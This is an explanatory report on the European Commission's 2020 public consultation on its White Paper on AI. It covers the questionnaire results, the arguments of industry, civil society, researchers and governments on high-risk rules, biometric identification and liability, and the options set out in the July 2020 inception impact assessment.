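# The public consultation on the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI and its results

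## What the Commission asked in 2020 and how respondents answered

On 19 February 2020 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, published a White Paper on artificial intelligence (AI) and invited anyone to comment on it. A white paper is a non-binding policy document in which the Commission sets out what it is considering before it drafts any law. Fourteen months later, this one led to the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology (DG CNECT) ran the public consultation, which closed on 14 June 2020. It drew 1,215 answers to an online questionnaire and more than 450 position papers, which were free-text documents that respondents sent with the questionnaire or instead of it.

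### The proposals in the White Paper

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) aimed to increase the use of AI in Europe and to address the risks of some of its uses. It had a separate part for each aim and did not cover military AI.

The Commission called the part on support an "ecosystem of excellence". Its starting point was that Europe invested too little in AI. Investors had put in about €3.2 billion in 2016, compared with about €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. The Commission wanted to attract more than €20 billion a year over the following decade. To that end, it proposed six lines of action on coordination with the member states, research and testing centres, skills, help for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), a partnership with industry, and the use of AI by public services.

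The part on regulation, the "ecosystem of trust", mattered more for what followed. The Commission held that EU law on data protection, discrimination, consumer rights and product safety already applied to AI, but was hard to enforce when nobody could trace how a system had reached a decision. Product-safety law also had gaps. For instance, it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own, and it did little to address products whose behaviour changes after sale. The Commission concluded that a new law specifically on AI might be needed, and that its duties should apply only to high-risk applications.

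Chapter 5 of the White Paper, which the EU Monitor website carries as the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)65* (2020), contains the test for deciding what counts as high-risk. It has two steps, and an application has to meet both:

1. The sector is one where significant risks can be expected. The law would list these sectors exhaustively; the Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector.
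2. The particular use within that sector is likely to cause significant risks, such as injury, death, serious damage or legal effects on a person.

The Commission illustrated the test with a hospital's appointment-scheduling system. The system meets the first condition because healthcare would be on the list, but it fails the second because a fault would not normally endanger anyone, so the new duties would not apply. The test alone would also exclude dangerous uses in unlisted sectors, so the Commission added exceptions that would count as high-risk in any sector. It named AI used in recruitment or in ways that affect workers' rights, and remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance from bodily features, for example by facial recognition in a public place.

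Makers and users of high-risk applications would face five kinds of requirement. Training data would have to be broad and representative enough to avoid dangerous or discriminatory results. Developers would have to keep records of the data and methods they used. They would also have to tell buyers the system's purpose, accuracy and limits. The system itself would have to be robust and accurate. Finally, a human would have to oversee it, and the form of oversight would depend on the use. For example, only a person could reject an application for social security benefits, while a stop button might be enough for a driverless car. Remote biometric identification would face additional requirements, and the Commission promised a "broad European debate" on whether any circumstances could justify its use in public places.

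High-risk applications would undergo a conformity assessment before going on sale, in which the maker or an outside body would check that they met the requirements. Makers of other AI could adopt a voluntary quality label, but would then have to follow its rules.

### The questionnaire

Two lobby groups, AmCham EU (the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU) and ACT (an association of app developers), published their completed forms, which preserve the form's exact wording. Both documents are titled *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The form's three sections covered the support measures, the regulatory options, and the rules on safety and liability, which the Commission had analysed in a separate report issued alongside the White Paper.

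For most questions, respondents either rated each item in a list or chose from fixed answers. The ratings ran from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"), with a "no opinion" option. An example of the fixed-answer format is the question of whether existing EU law could deal with respondents' concerns about AI. They could answer that it was fully sufficient, that it "may have some gaps" or that a new law was needed, or they could give a different answer or express no view. Many questions also had a text box limited to 500 characters, or perhaps 80 words, and respondents could upload a document at the end.

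Respondents had to fill in only the fields on identity and privacy. Many skipped substantive questions, so the percentages for different questions are based on different numbers of respondents. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), prepared for the Commission, analysed 6,667 answers to 18 free-text questions. On average, each of these questions received about 370 answers, or three for every ten respondents.

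A known weakness of such rating scales is that respondents can give every item a 5, because they don't have to choose between items. High scores across the board are therefore to be expected, and the order of the items is more informative than their scores. ACT complained that the question listing concerns was "framed negatively", because AI could endanger safety but could also greatly improve it, and the form had no matching list of benefits. The French aerospace company Thales made much the same remark in its response.

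The Commission first set the closing date at 19 May, then moved it to 31 May. Irina Orssich, a DG CNECT official, said during the Covid-19 crisis that the Commission did not foresee going beyond 31 May, though this could change, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In April, when offices across Europe were closed because of Covid-19, the Commission extended the deadline to 14 June. Agence Europe's *Public consultation on artificial intelligence extended to June 14* (2020) reported that this was to give stakeholders more time to respond.

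### Who answered

The Commission released the results on 17 July 2020 in a summary report, a statistical overview of the questionnaire answers, which it posted on the results page for the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Unless another source is named, the percentages below come from that report. It sorted the 1,215 respondents as follows:

| Type of respondent | Number | Share |
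|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 406 | 33% |
| Companies and business associations | 352 | 29% |
| Civil society (NGOs, trade unions, consumer groups) | 160 | 13% |
| Academic and research institutions | 152 | 13% |
| Public authorities | 73 | 6% |
| Others | 72 | 6% |

Some sources give other totals. The Commission's count of everything it received is "over 1,250", which includes position papers from people who did not fill in the questionnaire, according to *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), a notice from the electronics industry association AENEAS. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), by the political scientists Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, gives 1,216, based on the individual responses. The difference of one probably comes from how the data file was compiled, and it affects no percentage.

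Their breakdown shows that 460 of the 1,216 contributions, well over a third, carried no information on who had sent them, which the Commission's table does not show. Respondents could ask the Commission to publish only their type, their country and their answers, so outside researchers cannot check who sent these contributions. Tallberg and colleagues could identify just 132 private citizens, against the 406 in the Commission's count, so many of the anonymous contributors were presumably citizens.

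### Support measures and concerns

AENEAS reported that nine in ten respondents rated action on skills as important or very important, the highest share for any of the support measures. Support for research and innovation followed with 88%, and work with the member states with 87%. Partnerships with industry and public-sector adoption of AI each had 72%, and a special focus on SMEs came last with 69%. When the Commission asked where the EU and its member states should coordinate, research excellence (89%) and skills (86%) again ranked highest, followed by testing facilities (76%) and European data spaces (75%).

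90% of respondents rated possible breaches of fundamental rights by AI as an important or very important concern. The figures were 87% for discriminatory outcomes and 82% for danger to safety. Unexplainable decisions, inaccuracy and the difficulty of getting compensation ranked lower.

Respondents rated how important the concern about fundamental rights was, so the 90% figure doesn't show how likely they thought violations were. Someone who thought violations rare but grave would also have ticked 5. Wahl's *Commission* (2020), a news item in the criminal-law journal eucrim, reported that 90% of participants "fear" such violations, which could be misread as a claim about likelihood.

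Respondents were more divided on what should follow in law. 42% wanted a new law, and another 33% thought existing law might have gaps, which is often reported as support for amending it. Only 3% found current law fully sufficient. The rest gave another answer or had no opinion. The form allowed only one choice, so respondents who saw gaps in existing law and also wanted a new one could report only one of those views. The 42% and the 33% are therefore less opposed than they look.

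### High-risk applications

The Commission then asked whether new compulsory requirements should be limited to high-risk applications; 42.5% said yes and 30.6% said no. The question began "If you think that new rules are necessary", so a "no" most naturally means that the requirements should extend beyond high-risk applications. Respondents could specify how far only in a text box.

A follow-up question asked whether respondents agreed with the White Paper's way of deciding what is high-risk, in other words with the two-step test. The result was 59% in favour, which sounds like a clear endorsement. But only 449 people answered. The arithmetic runs:

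- 59% of 449 is about 265 people;
- 265 out of 1,215 is about 22% of all respondents.

Roughly one in five respondents said they supported the test, and most of the others gave no answer.

The two completed forms suggest why so few respondents answered the follow-up question. It appears in AmCham EU's form but not in ACT's. ACT had answered "Other" to the question about limiting duties to high-risk applications, whereas AmCham EU appears to have said yes. If the software showed the follow-up only to those who said yes, the numbers fit, because 42.5% of 1,215 is about 516 respondents, and 449 of them answering would be a normal rate. Two forms can't prove this. But if it is right, the 59% comes entirely from respondents who already accepted regulating only high-risk applications, and it excludes the critics who would have been most likely to reject the test. Even among those who accepted that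 limit, about four in ten did not endorse the test.

### Requirements and remote biometric identification

A large majority of respondents supported each proposed requirement. Clear liability and safety rules had the most support (91%), followed by information about the system's purpose and nature (89%), robustness and accuracy (89%), human oversight (85%), the quality of training data (84%) and record-keeping (83%). The White Paper's list of requirements for high-risk applications does not include liability rules. The Commission added them to the form, in the place where the list has the special requirements for biometric identification. Only eight percentage points separate the highest and lowest figures, so the ranking is weak evidence of which requirement respondents would have given up first.

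The requirements received much less attention in the position papers, where respondents chose their own subjects. Renda and colleagues screened 408 of these papers and found that 54% did not mention the requirements. At least 23% broadly agreed with the Commission's approach to the requirements, and at least 12% broadly disagreed. Human oversight was mentioned most often (109 times), and robustness and accuracy least often (66 times).

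Remote biometric identification had its own question, with answers that ran from no further rules to a complete ban. Respondents split widely:

| Answer on use in publicly accessible spaces | Share |
|---|---|
| Never allow it | 28% |
| No use until specific EU guidelines or legislation are in place | 29% |
| Allow it only in certain cases or under conditions | 15% |
| Impose other special requirements | 4.5% |
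| No further guidelines or regulation needed | 6% |
| No opinion | 17% |

More than half wanted either a ban or a halt until the EU had acted, though no single answer reached a third. Hardly anyone was content with the existing rules. The ban and the halt were different demands, because the halt would end once the EU adopted rules, and those rules might permit the technology.

The position papers again differed. Only 19 of the 408 (4.7%) argued for a ban in public spaces, while seven called for a moratorium and 19 for tight conditions. Part of the gap arises because organisations write most position papers. Most of it probably arises because everyone who filled in the questionnaire saw a question on the issue, while Renda and colleagues counted 93 papers that raised it unprompted. About one in five of those 93 called for a ban, which is not so far from the 28% in the questionnaire.

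### Enforcement, label and liability

To ensure that AI complied with the rules, 62% favoured combining checks before sale with enforcement afterwards. Another option, external conformity assessment, was chosen by 28%, while 21% chose self-assessment by the maker and 3% chose surveillance after sale alone. These shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. The combined option did not specify who would do the checks before sale, which would greatly affect companies' costs. AmCham EU wrote that it supported self-assessment by makers followed by investigation by authorities, but a consumer group that wanted outside inspectors could have chosen the same option.

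The voluntary label for AI outside the high-risk class divided people: 50.5% thought it useful and 34% did not.

Liability rules determine who pays when an AI system causes harm. The EU's Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to pay for damage caused by defective products, but with AI a victim may be unable to prove the defect or that it caused the damage. Wahl reported that 60.7% of respondents wanted the directive revised to cover the risks of certain AI applications. On national liability rules, 47% wanted them adapted for all AI applications; the form also offered the option of adapting them only for specific applications.

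### Why the percentages are not public opinion

Respondents to the Commission's consultation chose to take part. An opinion poll instead selects people at random from a known population, so a sample of a thousand can represent millions within a calculable margin of error. The Commission's respondents had heard of the consultation, cared enough about AI policy to complete a long form, and had time to do so in the first months of the pandemic. They included 406 citizens, from a Union of some 447 million people, and nothing suggests that these citizens were typical of the population. More responses would not have solved this problem, because people who don't take part may differ from those who do, however many respond.

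*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis on this consultation, cites research finding that EU consultations are open to all on paper but favour groups with money and technical expertise. Tallberg and colleagues describe the evidence as more mixed. Some studies find that the Commission has reduced the bias, while others find participation skewed towards business, especially on technical subjects that attract little public attention. They saw no grave imbalance in the 505 EU-based organisations they analysed, apart from a large contingent based in Belgium, where lobby groups keep their Brussels offices. But nobody knows the full population of organisations with a stake in AI, so nobody can measure how representative the participants were, and the researchers were cautious about generalising beyond them.

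The way responses were counted also distorts the overall percentages. Each response had equal weight, whether it came from one person or from an association with thousands of members, and a company could respond in addition to the association that represents it. The percentages therefore depend on how many respondents of each type replied, and views differed between types.

Some results depend less than others on the mix of respondents. The 3% who found current law fully sufficient come to at most 36 people. Even if all of them had been among the 352 business respondents, nine in ten of those businesses would still not have chosen that answer, and no plausible change in the mix would have produced a majority for doing nothing. The result on limiting duties to high-risk applications is more sensitive to who responded. Yes led no by twelve points, or about 145 people, and one well-organised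 campaign on either side could have erased or doubled that lead.

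## What industry, civil society, researchers and governments argued

Tallberg and colleagues used the individual answers to measure how far views differed between types of respondent, which the overall percentages do not show. They excluded anonymous contributions, private citizens and 119 responses from outside the EU, leaving 505 organisations: 201 companies and business associations, 109 NGOs and consumer groups, 85 academic institutions, and 110 others, including trade unions and public authorities.

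### How far the groups differed

The researchers gave each organisation two scores between 1 and 5. One was its average rating of the six concerns on the form, such as safety and discrimination. The other was its average rating of the six proposed requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping. They then used regression models to estimate a mean for each group:

| Group | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
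|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer groups | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses rated the requirements lower than the other three groups, whose ratings were similar. A 4 on the form meant "important", so even the average business in the sample considered the requirements important. Technology companies appeared about 0.4 points less concerned than other businesses, but their answers varied so much that this difference could be due to chance. Their support for strict rules was statistically indistinguishable from that of other businesses.

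The gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. Tallberg and colleagues measured that strength using the commercial part of the Global AI Index, which covers factors such as the number and funding of AI start-ups. From the bottom to the top of its ten-point scale, the predicted concern of a business fell from about 4.1 to 3.8, and its support for strict rules fell from 4.4 to 4.1. The researchers had expected this because they reasoned that companies in such countries have more to gain from an open European market, while NGOs there have already encountered more of the problems. Their data confirm the pattern but do not test these reasons. The data also exclude organisations that lobbied only in other ways.

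The second score measures how important an organisation thought a requirement was, not how many AI systems should have to meet it. A company could rate human oversight 5 and still want it to apply to very few products. According to the Commission's figures, 54.6% of business respondents wanted new duties limited to high-risk applications, compared with 42.5% of all respondents. If both percentages are based on all respondents in each group, about 38% of those outside business wanted this limit.

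### What counts as AI

The definition of AI determines which systems a law on AI can cover. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), which represents the digital industry, suggested using the definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. The association argued that sharing a definition with countries outside Europe would help everyone understand which systems the law covered, though it conceded that no definition would be perfect. In its comments on liability, it called AI a difficult starting point for rules meant to be neutral between technologies.

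Access Now (2020), an international digital rights group, wrote throughout about "AI/ADM systems", where ADM stands for automated decision-making. ADM includes programs that follow fixed rules without learning from data. The group argued that harm depends more on how an institution uses a system than on the technology inside it. A law with this scope would cover far more software than one limited to machine learning.

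Academics at Cambridge, Valencia and Copenhagen pointed out that some services that companies present as AI rely heavily on poorly paid human workers (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, 2020). They wanted some of the requirements to apply to these services too, so that a company could not avoid the law by hiring people to do part of the system's work.

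Belfield and colleagues also disagreed with industry about multi-purpose components, which one company supplies and others build into their products. DIGITALEUROPE argued that a supplier who provides AI through the cloud may have no control over its use, and should not be liable for uses that the contract excludes. Belfield and colleagues called it "clearly insufficient" for suppliers only to offer contract terms that let their customers comply. They argued that the component might be the part that needed inspection, and they expected such components to become more general and more common.

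### The high-risk test

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the direction of the whole proposal in its *Response to the European Commission's Consultation on the White Paper* (2020). It wrote that the Commission had embraced the precautionary principle, which broadly means restricting a technology before there is firm evidence of harm, and that this would slow the adoption of AI. Belfield and colleagues compared AI with other engineering, writing that a builder must meet strict requirements before building a bridge, so it made no sense to hold the self-driving car that crosses it to a lower standard.

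Industry bodies mostly accepted the two-step test and tried to narrow it. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the particular use to count for more than the sector, and a strict limit on the exceptions that would be high-risk in any sector. It pointed out that the second step was circular, because that step defined a high-risk use as one in which significant risks were likely. It also asked the Commission to drop "immaterial damage" from the definition of risk, since the term could mean anything from lost data to emotional distress and companies could not plan around it. Belfield and colleagues wanted to keep the term because it covered privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. Without it, the test would mainly cover physical injury and property damage, and would miss much of what worried respondents most.

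The two sides also disagreed about who should decide whether a use was high-risk. DIGITALEUROPE favoured letting the companies that develop and use a system assess its risk, taking account of safeguards such as human oversight. Belfield and colleagues replied that safeguards determine whether a system is acceptable but do not make the area of use less dangerous. Access Now cited experience with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lets the organisation processing the data judge whether the risk is high enough to require a full assessment. The group considered this a significant loophole.

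Oxford researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI supported the two steps in *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), but criticised the wording because both steps referred to risks that were "expected" or "likely". Catastrophes are usually unlikely, so an AI system in a nuclear power plant might not be classed as high-risk, even though a single accident would be disastrous. The researchers wanted the Commission to define risk as a combination of probability and severity. DIGITALEUROPE asked for nearly the same thing, but because it feared that regulators would look only at how severe a harm could be and ignore how improbable it was.

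Researchers also wanted the test to cover harm to society that is too small to notice in any one person. *Additional Comments on the White Paper* (2020), from the US non-profit Future of Life Institute, gave the example of an algorithm that selects what people see online and slightly reduces each user's wish to vote. The effect on one person would be impossible to measure, but across millions it could change an election. The institute wanted the Commission to treat systems capable of such effects as high-risk. The Centre for the Governance of AI suggested taking the number of users into account, which would also spare small companies, but it advised caution because this kind of influence is hard to prove. It noted that a widespread claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalise users had not held up on closer inspection.

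Several respondents thought that two classes of risk were too few. The Future of Life Institute argued that if only the top class carried duties, companies would first lobby to keep that class small and then argue that their own products fell outside it. It recommended looking at the five levels proposed by Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body:

1. Systems with negligible potential for harm would face no special rules.
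2. Systems with some potential for harm would need, for example, a published risk assessment.
3. Systems with regular or significant potential for harm would also need approval before use.
4. Systems with serious potential for harm would be under continuous supervision.
5. Systems with an untenable potential for harm would face a partial or complete ban.

The EU already sorted medical devices into four classes, so the idea had a precedent in European law.

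Access Now rejected the division into high and low risk as the starting point. It wanted anyone who develops or uses an AI system, in any sector, to show first that the system does not violate human rights. The results of this human rights impact assessment would decide which safeguards applied. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe also called for mandatory assessments for all AI applications. The Open Society European Policy Institute, in its response *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (Valenti and Beltrà, 2020), wanted rules for every use that presents risks to people and a separate regime for the public sector. It reasoned that states have a duty to protect human rights and that people depend on the services states provide.

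Industry objected mainly to the cost of regulation. DIGITALEUROPE wrote that small companies already found EU rules a burden and that over-prescriptive ones would deter them from investing in AI. Access Now proposed national centres of expertise to help small companies with their assessments, and noted that an assessment might find no risk to mitigate. Belfield and colleagues took a middle position, proposing to start with the high-risk areas, make sure the system works, and then consider extending it.

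The German Banking Industry Committee, which spoke for about 1,700 banks, called for minimum standards even for low-risk AI in its *Consultation on the European White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Some other business bodies wanted no new rules for such systems. Banks are used to close supervision, which may explain why they objected less to such rules.

The question about the two-step test may have appeared only for respondents who accepted limiting duties to high-risk applications, and more completed forms fit this pattern. The question is missing from the forms of the German banks and the Open Society institute, which both answered "Other" on the limit, and it appears in the response by Belfield and colleagues, who accepted the limit. AmCham EU wrote its support for the test in the box for "Other", so the 59% endorsement figure probably leaves out some respondents who supported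 the test with reservations.

### Who should check, and how

AmCham EU preferred self-assessment, arguing that formal assessments before sale could hold back innovation and deter companies from launching services in Europe. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to limit even self-assessment to the most dangerous cases, where AI could seriously harm health and safety. It also suggested voluntary certification of a company's procedures for developing AI, so that a certified company could release new versions without a fresh assessment each time.

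Belfield and colleagues argued that self-assessment would fail because small companies would have to build their own assessment systems, developers are often not experts in the harm their products can do, and cases such as Volkswagen and Boeing had shown the danger of letting firms check their own work. They wanted independent centres to test high-risk systems before sale, and to test those already in use when the law took effect.

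DIGITALEUROPE said small companies could not afford expensive, repeated assessments, while Belfield and colleagues said outside centres would save these companies money and give them advice. Neither gave cost figures, so their submissions don't show who was right. DIGITALEUROPE also praised the existing rules for vehicles as well established and wanted to keep them. It said these rules require most vehicle systems to pass an outside assessment. It therefore objected mainly to a new, separate system of outside checks for AI.

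A harder problem for outside testing is that the methods may not exist. The Centre for the Governance of AI supported independent assessment but quoted a finding by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that testing of AI was "nowhere close" to ensuring safety in critical systems. It wanted the EU to fund research on testing. A trade union proposal quoted by Tallberg and colleagues faces the same difficulty. The union wanted to ban machine-learning software that makes decisions about workers or forms part of a safety-critical system, unless its decisions could be explained. But the Oxford centre reported little agreement among researchers on what an explainable system is or how to measure explainability.

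Systems that keep learning after sale are also difficult to assess, because they gradually become different from the product that passed the test. The Future of Life Institute wanted assessors to set a date for the next examination each time they assessed a system. This is fairly simple for a voice assistant, where one central model serves every customer. It is much harder for cleaning robots that each learn from a different office, so the institute suggested checking a random sample of them. DIGITALEUROPE had proposed certifying procedures because it wanted to avoid such repeated assessments.

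The popular option of combining checks before sale with later enforcement attracted both supporters and opponents of self-assessment by providers. Valenti and Beltrà chose it although they wanted to forbid self-assessment, which AmCham EU wanted to allow.

Some respondents also opposed the voluntary label for lower-risk AI for opposite reasons. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google said it would "rather not" have one because the label would burden small companies and favour large ones that could afford to comply. Valenti and Beltrà also ticked "rather not", one of the fixed answers on the form, but because they argued that voluntary schemes had proved ineffective in the digital economy and should never replace legal duties. The 34% who did not find the label useful thus included respondents who thought it asked too much of companies and others who thought it asked too little.

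### Remote biometric identification

DIGITALEUROPE argued that the GDPR and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights already applied to facial recognition, and that the Commission should identify gaps in them before adding rules. It mentioned useful applications, such as finding missing children. As safeguards, it proposed that a trained person take any decision that affects someone's rights and that a competent body oversee surveillance. AmCham EU wanted to allow the technology, with guidance to give people confidence in it.

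Access Now answered that existing law had failed to prevent member states from deploying unlawful systems. Together with 44 civil society organisations, it called for an indefinite ban on biometric processing that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces. It also called for bans on predictive policing, general scoring of citizens, and the use of AI alone to decide who receives essential public services. Valenti and Beltrà likewise chose the option of never allowing biometric identification in public spaces.

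The German Banking Industry Committee would have accepted only systems with an error rate close to zero. Even a system that wrongly flags one face in a thousand would flag about 1,000 innocent people in a crowd of a million. But a system that recognises everyone correctly is also the most effective at tracking them, and Access Now held that mass surveillance violates rights "no matter how efficient, cost effective or accurate" it becomes.

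A moratorium was a middle option between these positions. Belfield and colleagues supported one until the EU had adopted specific rules, and noted that Amazon, IBM and Microsoft were already reassessing the technology. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the independent authority that advises the EU institutions on privacy, also backed a moratorium in its June 2020 opinion. It wanted the pause to cover recognition by face, gait, voice and other signals, and to last until a democratic debate had taken place and safeguards were in place. It also asked for the classification of risk to be finer than the Commission's and to consider harm to communities and society.

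### Liability

DIGITALEUROPE saw "little to no gaps" in the Product Liability Directive, which a majority of respondents wanted revised. The association argued that the directive had worked through over 30 years of technological change and at most needed clarification, for example that software embedded in a product is part of that product.

One dispute was over the burden of proof, which normally lies with the victim. The Commission had raised the possibility of easing or reversing it for AI. DIGITALEUROPE was willing to consider this only in high-risk cases where proof was unreasonably hard, and even then it wanted producers to have to show only that they had followed the applicable safety rules. It warned that producers could not prove their innocence if they did not know how the customer had used the product.

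Industry was even less receptive to strict liability, under which someone must pay for damage without having been at fault. The Computer & Communications Industry Association said it would have "a chilling effect on innovation", as quoted by Tallberg and colleagues. DIGITALEUROPE would have accepted it only for death or injury in public spaces, where the victim and operator have no contract.

The Future of Life Institute wanted to make producers more liable. Under the directive, a producer could avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the product went on sale. The institute argued that this defence should not protect makers of systems that keep learning. It reasoned that such systems are known to develop in unforeseen ways, so the danger is foreseeable even if the particular failure is not. It added that producers can often repair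 software with an update, far more cheaply than recalling a physical product. It also wanted the law to require producers to monitor their systems after sale.

DIGITALEUROPE objected that when a system keeps learning, the fault may lie in data that the customer supplied. AmCham EU argued more broadly that nobody should be liable for problems they did not know about and could not influence. The Future of Life Institute accepted part of this argument, saying that a customer who disconnects a system from safety updates or deliberately trains it to cause harm might have to bear the loss. The remaining dispute was over who should pay when a system learned something harmful even though nobody had been careless.

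### Where the governments stood

National governments, which would have to negotiate any law, were also divided. Germany's federal government wrote that the White Paper covered the essential means of realising AI's potential and countering its risks, but it wanted stricter rules than the Commission had proposed. It objected that an application had to meet both conditions of the high-risk test, because some dangerous uses outside the listed sectors would then not be covered.

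Fourteen other member states took a different position in a joint paper, *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*, in October 2020, four months after the consultation had closed. The signatories, which included Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden but not Germany, warned against rules that would hold back innovation. They wanted the high-risk class to remain an exception and favoured self-regulation, voluntary labels and technical standards as a supplement to existing law. Governments therefore also disagreed about how much AI the law should cover, which was the main disagreement between industry and civil society.

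## The inception impact assessment of July 2020

On 23 July 2020, six days after releasing the questionnaire results, the Commission published an inception impact assessment for a law on AI. The Commission issued these notices early in its work on major proposals to set out, in a few pages, the problem, the aims and the options under study. The full impact assessment, which compares the costs and effects of the options, came later, with the proposal. In the notices' standard text, which also appears in *Collective bargaining agreements for self-employed*, the Commission invites views on its understanding of the problem and on possible solutions, as well as information about likely impacts. It also states that the notice does not prejudge its final decision.

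Anyone could comment until 10 September, a period of seven weeks that included the August holidays. The questionnaire had mostly covered separate points, whereas the notice presented whole legal packages side by side. Commenters responded in their own words, so they could rank the packages, attach conditions or criticise the list itself, but these free-text answers did not produce percentages.

### The problem and the aims

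The Commission's account of the problem, summarised in the law firm Orrick's *AI Update* (2020), largely followed the White Paper: AI could injure people or violate their rights, victims might be unable to prove what had gone wrong, and EU safety law had gaps. The Commission also warned that each member state might regulate AI separately if the EU did nothing.

According to the passage on discrimination quoted in EPIC's *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2020), documentation mattered because biased outcomes "might remain completely unperceived or difficult to challenge" without it. A rejected job applicant, for instance, rarely knows how the employer's software scored the other candidates.

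The main objective was to encourage safe and lawful AI that respects fundamental rights across the single market, in both the private and the public sector, "while ensuring inclusive societal outcomes". In *Next phase of the European AI regulation process*, ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, asked the Commission to add "fair" outcomes and to mention societal problems alongside ethical and legal ones. The European Banking Federation's *EBF response to the European Commission Inception Impact Assessment* (2020) pointed out that the description of the problem did not mention Europe's global competitiveness.

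A single-market aim fits Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws only if doing so helps the internal market to function. The warning about diverging national rules therefore mattered legally as well as economically. The adopted text, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), rests on Article 114 and on Article 16, which covers the protection of personal data.

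### The options

The Commission listed five options, numbered 0 to 4, although Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020) and the Center for Data Innovation counted four. The options' effects are easiest to compare for a single product, such as software that one company makes and employers buy to rank job applicants.

**Option 0** was to make no change. The software would still have to comply with existing law. EU equality directives prohibit discrimination in employment, and the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Data protection authorities and courts would continue to enforce these rules, but an applicant would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

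Under **Option 1 (soft law)**, the EU would encourage industry to regulate itself and would pass no new legislation. The company might check its software against a published list of questions and report on its own compliance, but it would face no penalty for ignoring the list. The Commission's expert group on AI had already published such a list, its final assessment list, on 17 July. One of its questions is whether users can flag bias or poor performance.

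**Option 2** was an EU law creating a voluntary label to show the market that an AI application was trustworthy. A company that wanted the label would have to meet its requirements. In the White Paper's version, these became binding on any company that joined, so enforcement would reach only companies that had volunteered. The label would also inform the employer who chooses the software rather than the job applicant who bears the consequences. EPIC made this argument about predictive policing and risk assessments, which authorities and companies use on people who never agreed to them.

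**Option 3: binding requirements.** These would cover matters such as transparency, accuracy and human oversight. The Commission listed three variants, which differed in the AI they covered:

- Option 3a covered only a limited category of AI, such as biometric identification. Software that ranks CVs would fall outside it. So, probably, would software that scores a candidate's face or voice in a video interview, because it assesses someone whose identity the employer already knows.
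- Option 3b covered high-risk AI. The White Paper had treated recruitment as high-risk in every sector, so the company would have to use representative data, keep records, tell employers the software's limits and make human oversight possible. If the Commission kept to the White Paper's plan, the software would also need a conformity assessment before sale, and authorities could investigate it afterwards.
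- Option 3c covered all AI. The ranking software would have much the same duties as under 3b, but a program that merely finds a free time for the interview would have duties too.

**Option 4** would combine the other options, with rules that depend on the level of risk. The ranking software might face binding requirements and prior checks, while the scheduling program could earn a label or follow voluntary guidance. This option came closest to the White Paper, which had proposed both binding rules and a label. The Commission's eventual choice also combined binding and voluntary rules.

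### What commenters wanted

The Commission received more than 130 comments, including from banks, software companies, research organisations, digital rights groups and ANEC, which represents consumers in the setting of technical standards. The comments that organisations published themselves show their arguments, but not how many commenters supported each option.

The financial industry preferred Option 1. The European Banking Federation wrote that a new law specifically on AI was not required. AFME, an association of banks and other firms in the wholesale financial markets, argued in its *Inception Impact Assessment* (2020) that its members already had to control the risks of their computer models and protect customers. The European Banking Federation did, however, ask the authorities for guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, which is not quite self-regulation, and it was uneasy that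 the Commission had not explained what self-reporting would involve.

The European Banking Federation and AFME could both accept binding rules for high-risk AI as long as the definition was right, and both opposed rules for all AI. The Federation wanted to cover only applications that could seriously harm people, "e.g. by putting their lives at risk". That definition might well exclude the ranking software. AFME's test included fundamental rights as well as safety, so recruitment would be harder to exclude. AFME also objected to designating whole sectors as high-risk, because a company from outside the sector could then offer the same service without the same duties. JBCE, which represents Japanese companies in Europe, combined two of the options in its *Feedback to Inception Impact Assessment on AI*. It proposed that the law cover only high-risk AI and that industry work out the detailed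 requirements through soft law.

EPIC, a privacy group based in Washington, wanted Option 3c. It argued that self-regulation had already failed in the United States, and cited a US government study in which facial recognition systems were up to 100 times more likely to produce a false match for a non-white person than for a white one. This finding supports rules on facial recognition, which even Option 3a could have provided. EPIC wanted the rules to cover all AI because, it said, information collected for a harmless purpose is often later used for a dangerous one. Its examples included the US Secret Service buying phone location data that ordinary apps had collected. But this concerns the reuse of data, which the GDPR already limits, more than the reuse of AI systems.

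EPIC's comment is also relevant to recruitment. In 2019, EPIC had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about HireVue, a company that claims its software can detect subjective qualities in job applicants. EPIC saw no evidence that AI could measure such traits accurately or fairly. If that is right, record-keeping and human oversight would not make the software acceptable, because its assessments would still be invalid.

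Other supporters of binding rules did not go as far as EPIC. SHERPA (2020), a research project on the ethics of AI, wanted a mandatory EU framework with checks before and after release. ALLAI favoured combining Options 2, 3a and 3b, with a European AI authority to supervise systems throughout their use. The Dutch AI Coalition, NL AIC, chose Option 4 but wanted the broad scope of 3c and separate regimes for different industries. It wrote that self-regulation alone should never be enough, because companies do not have the same incentives as governments to promote the public good.

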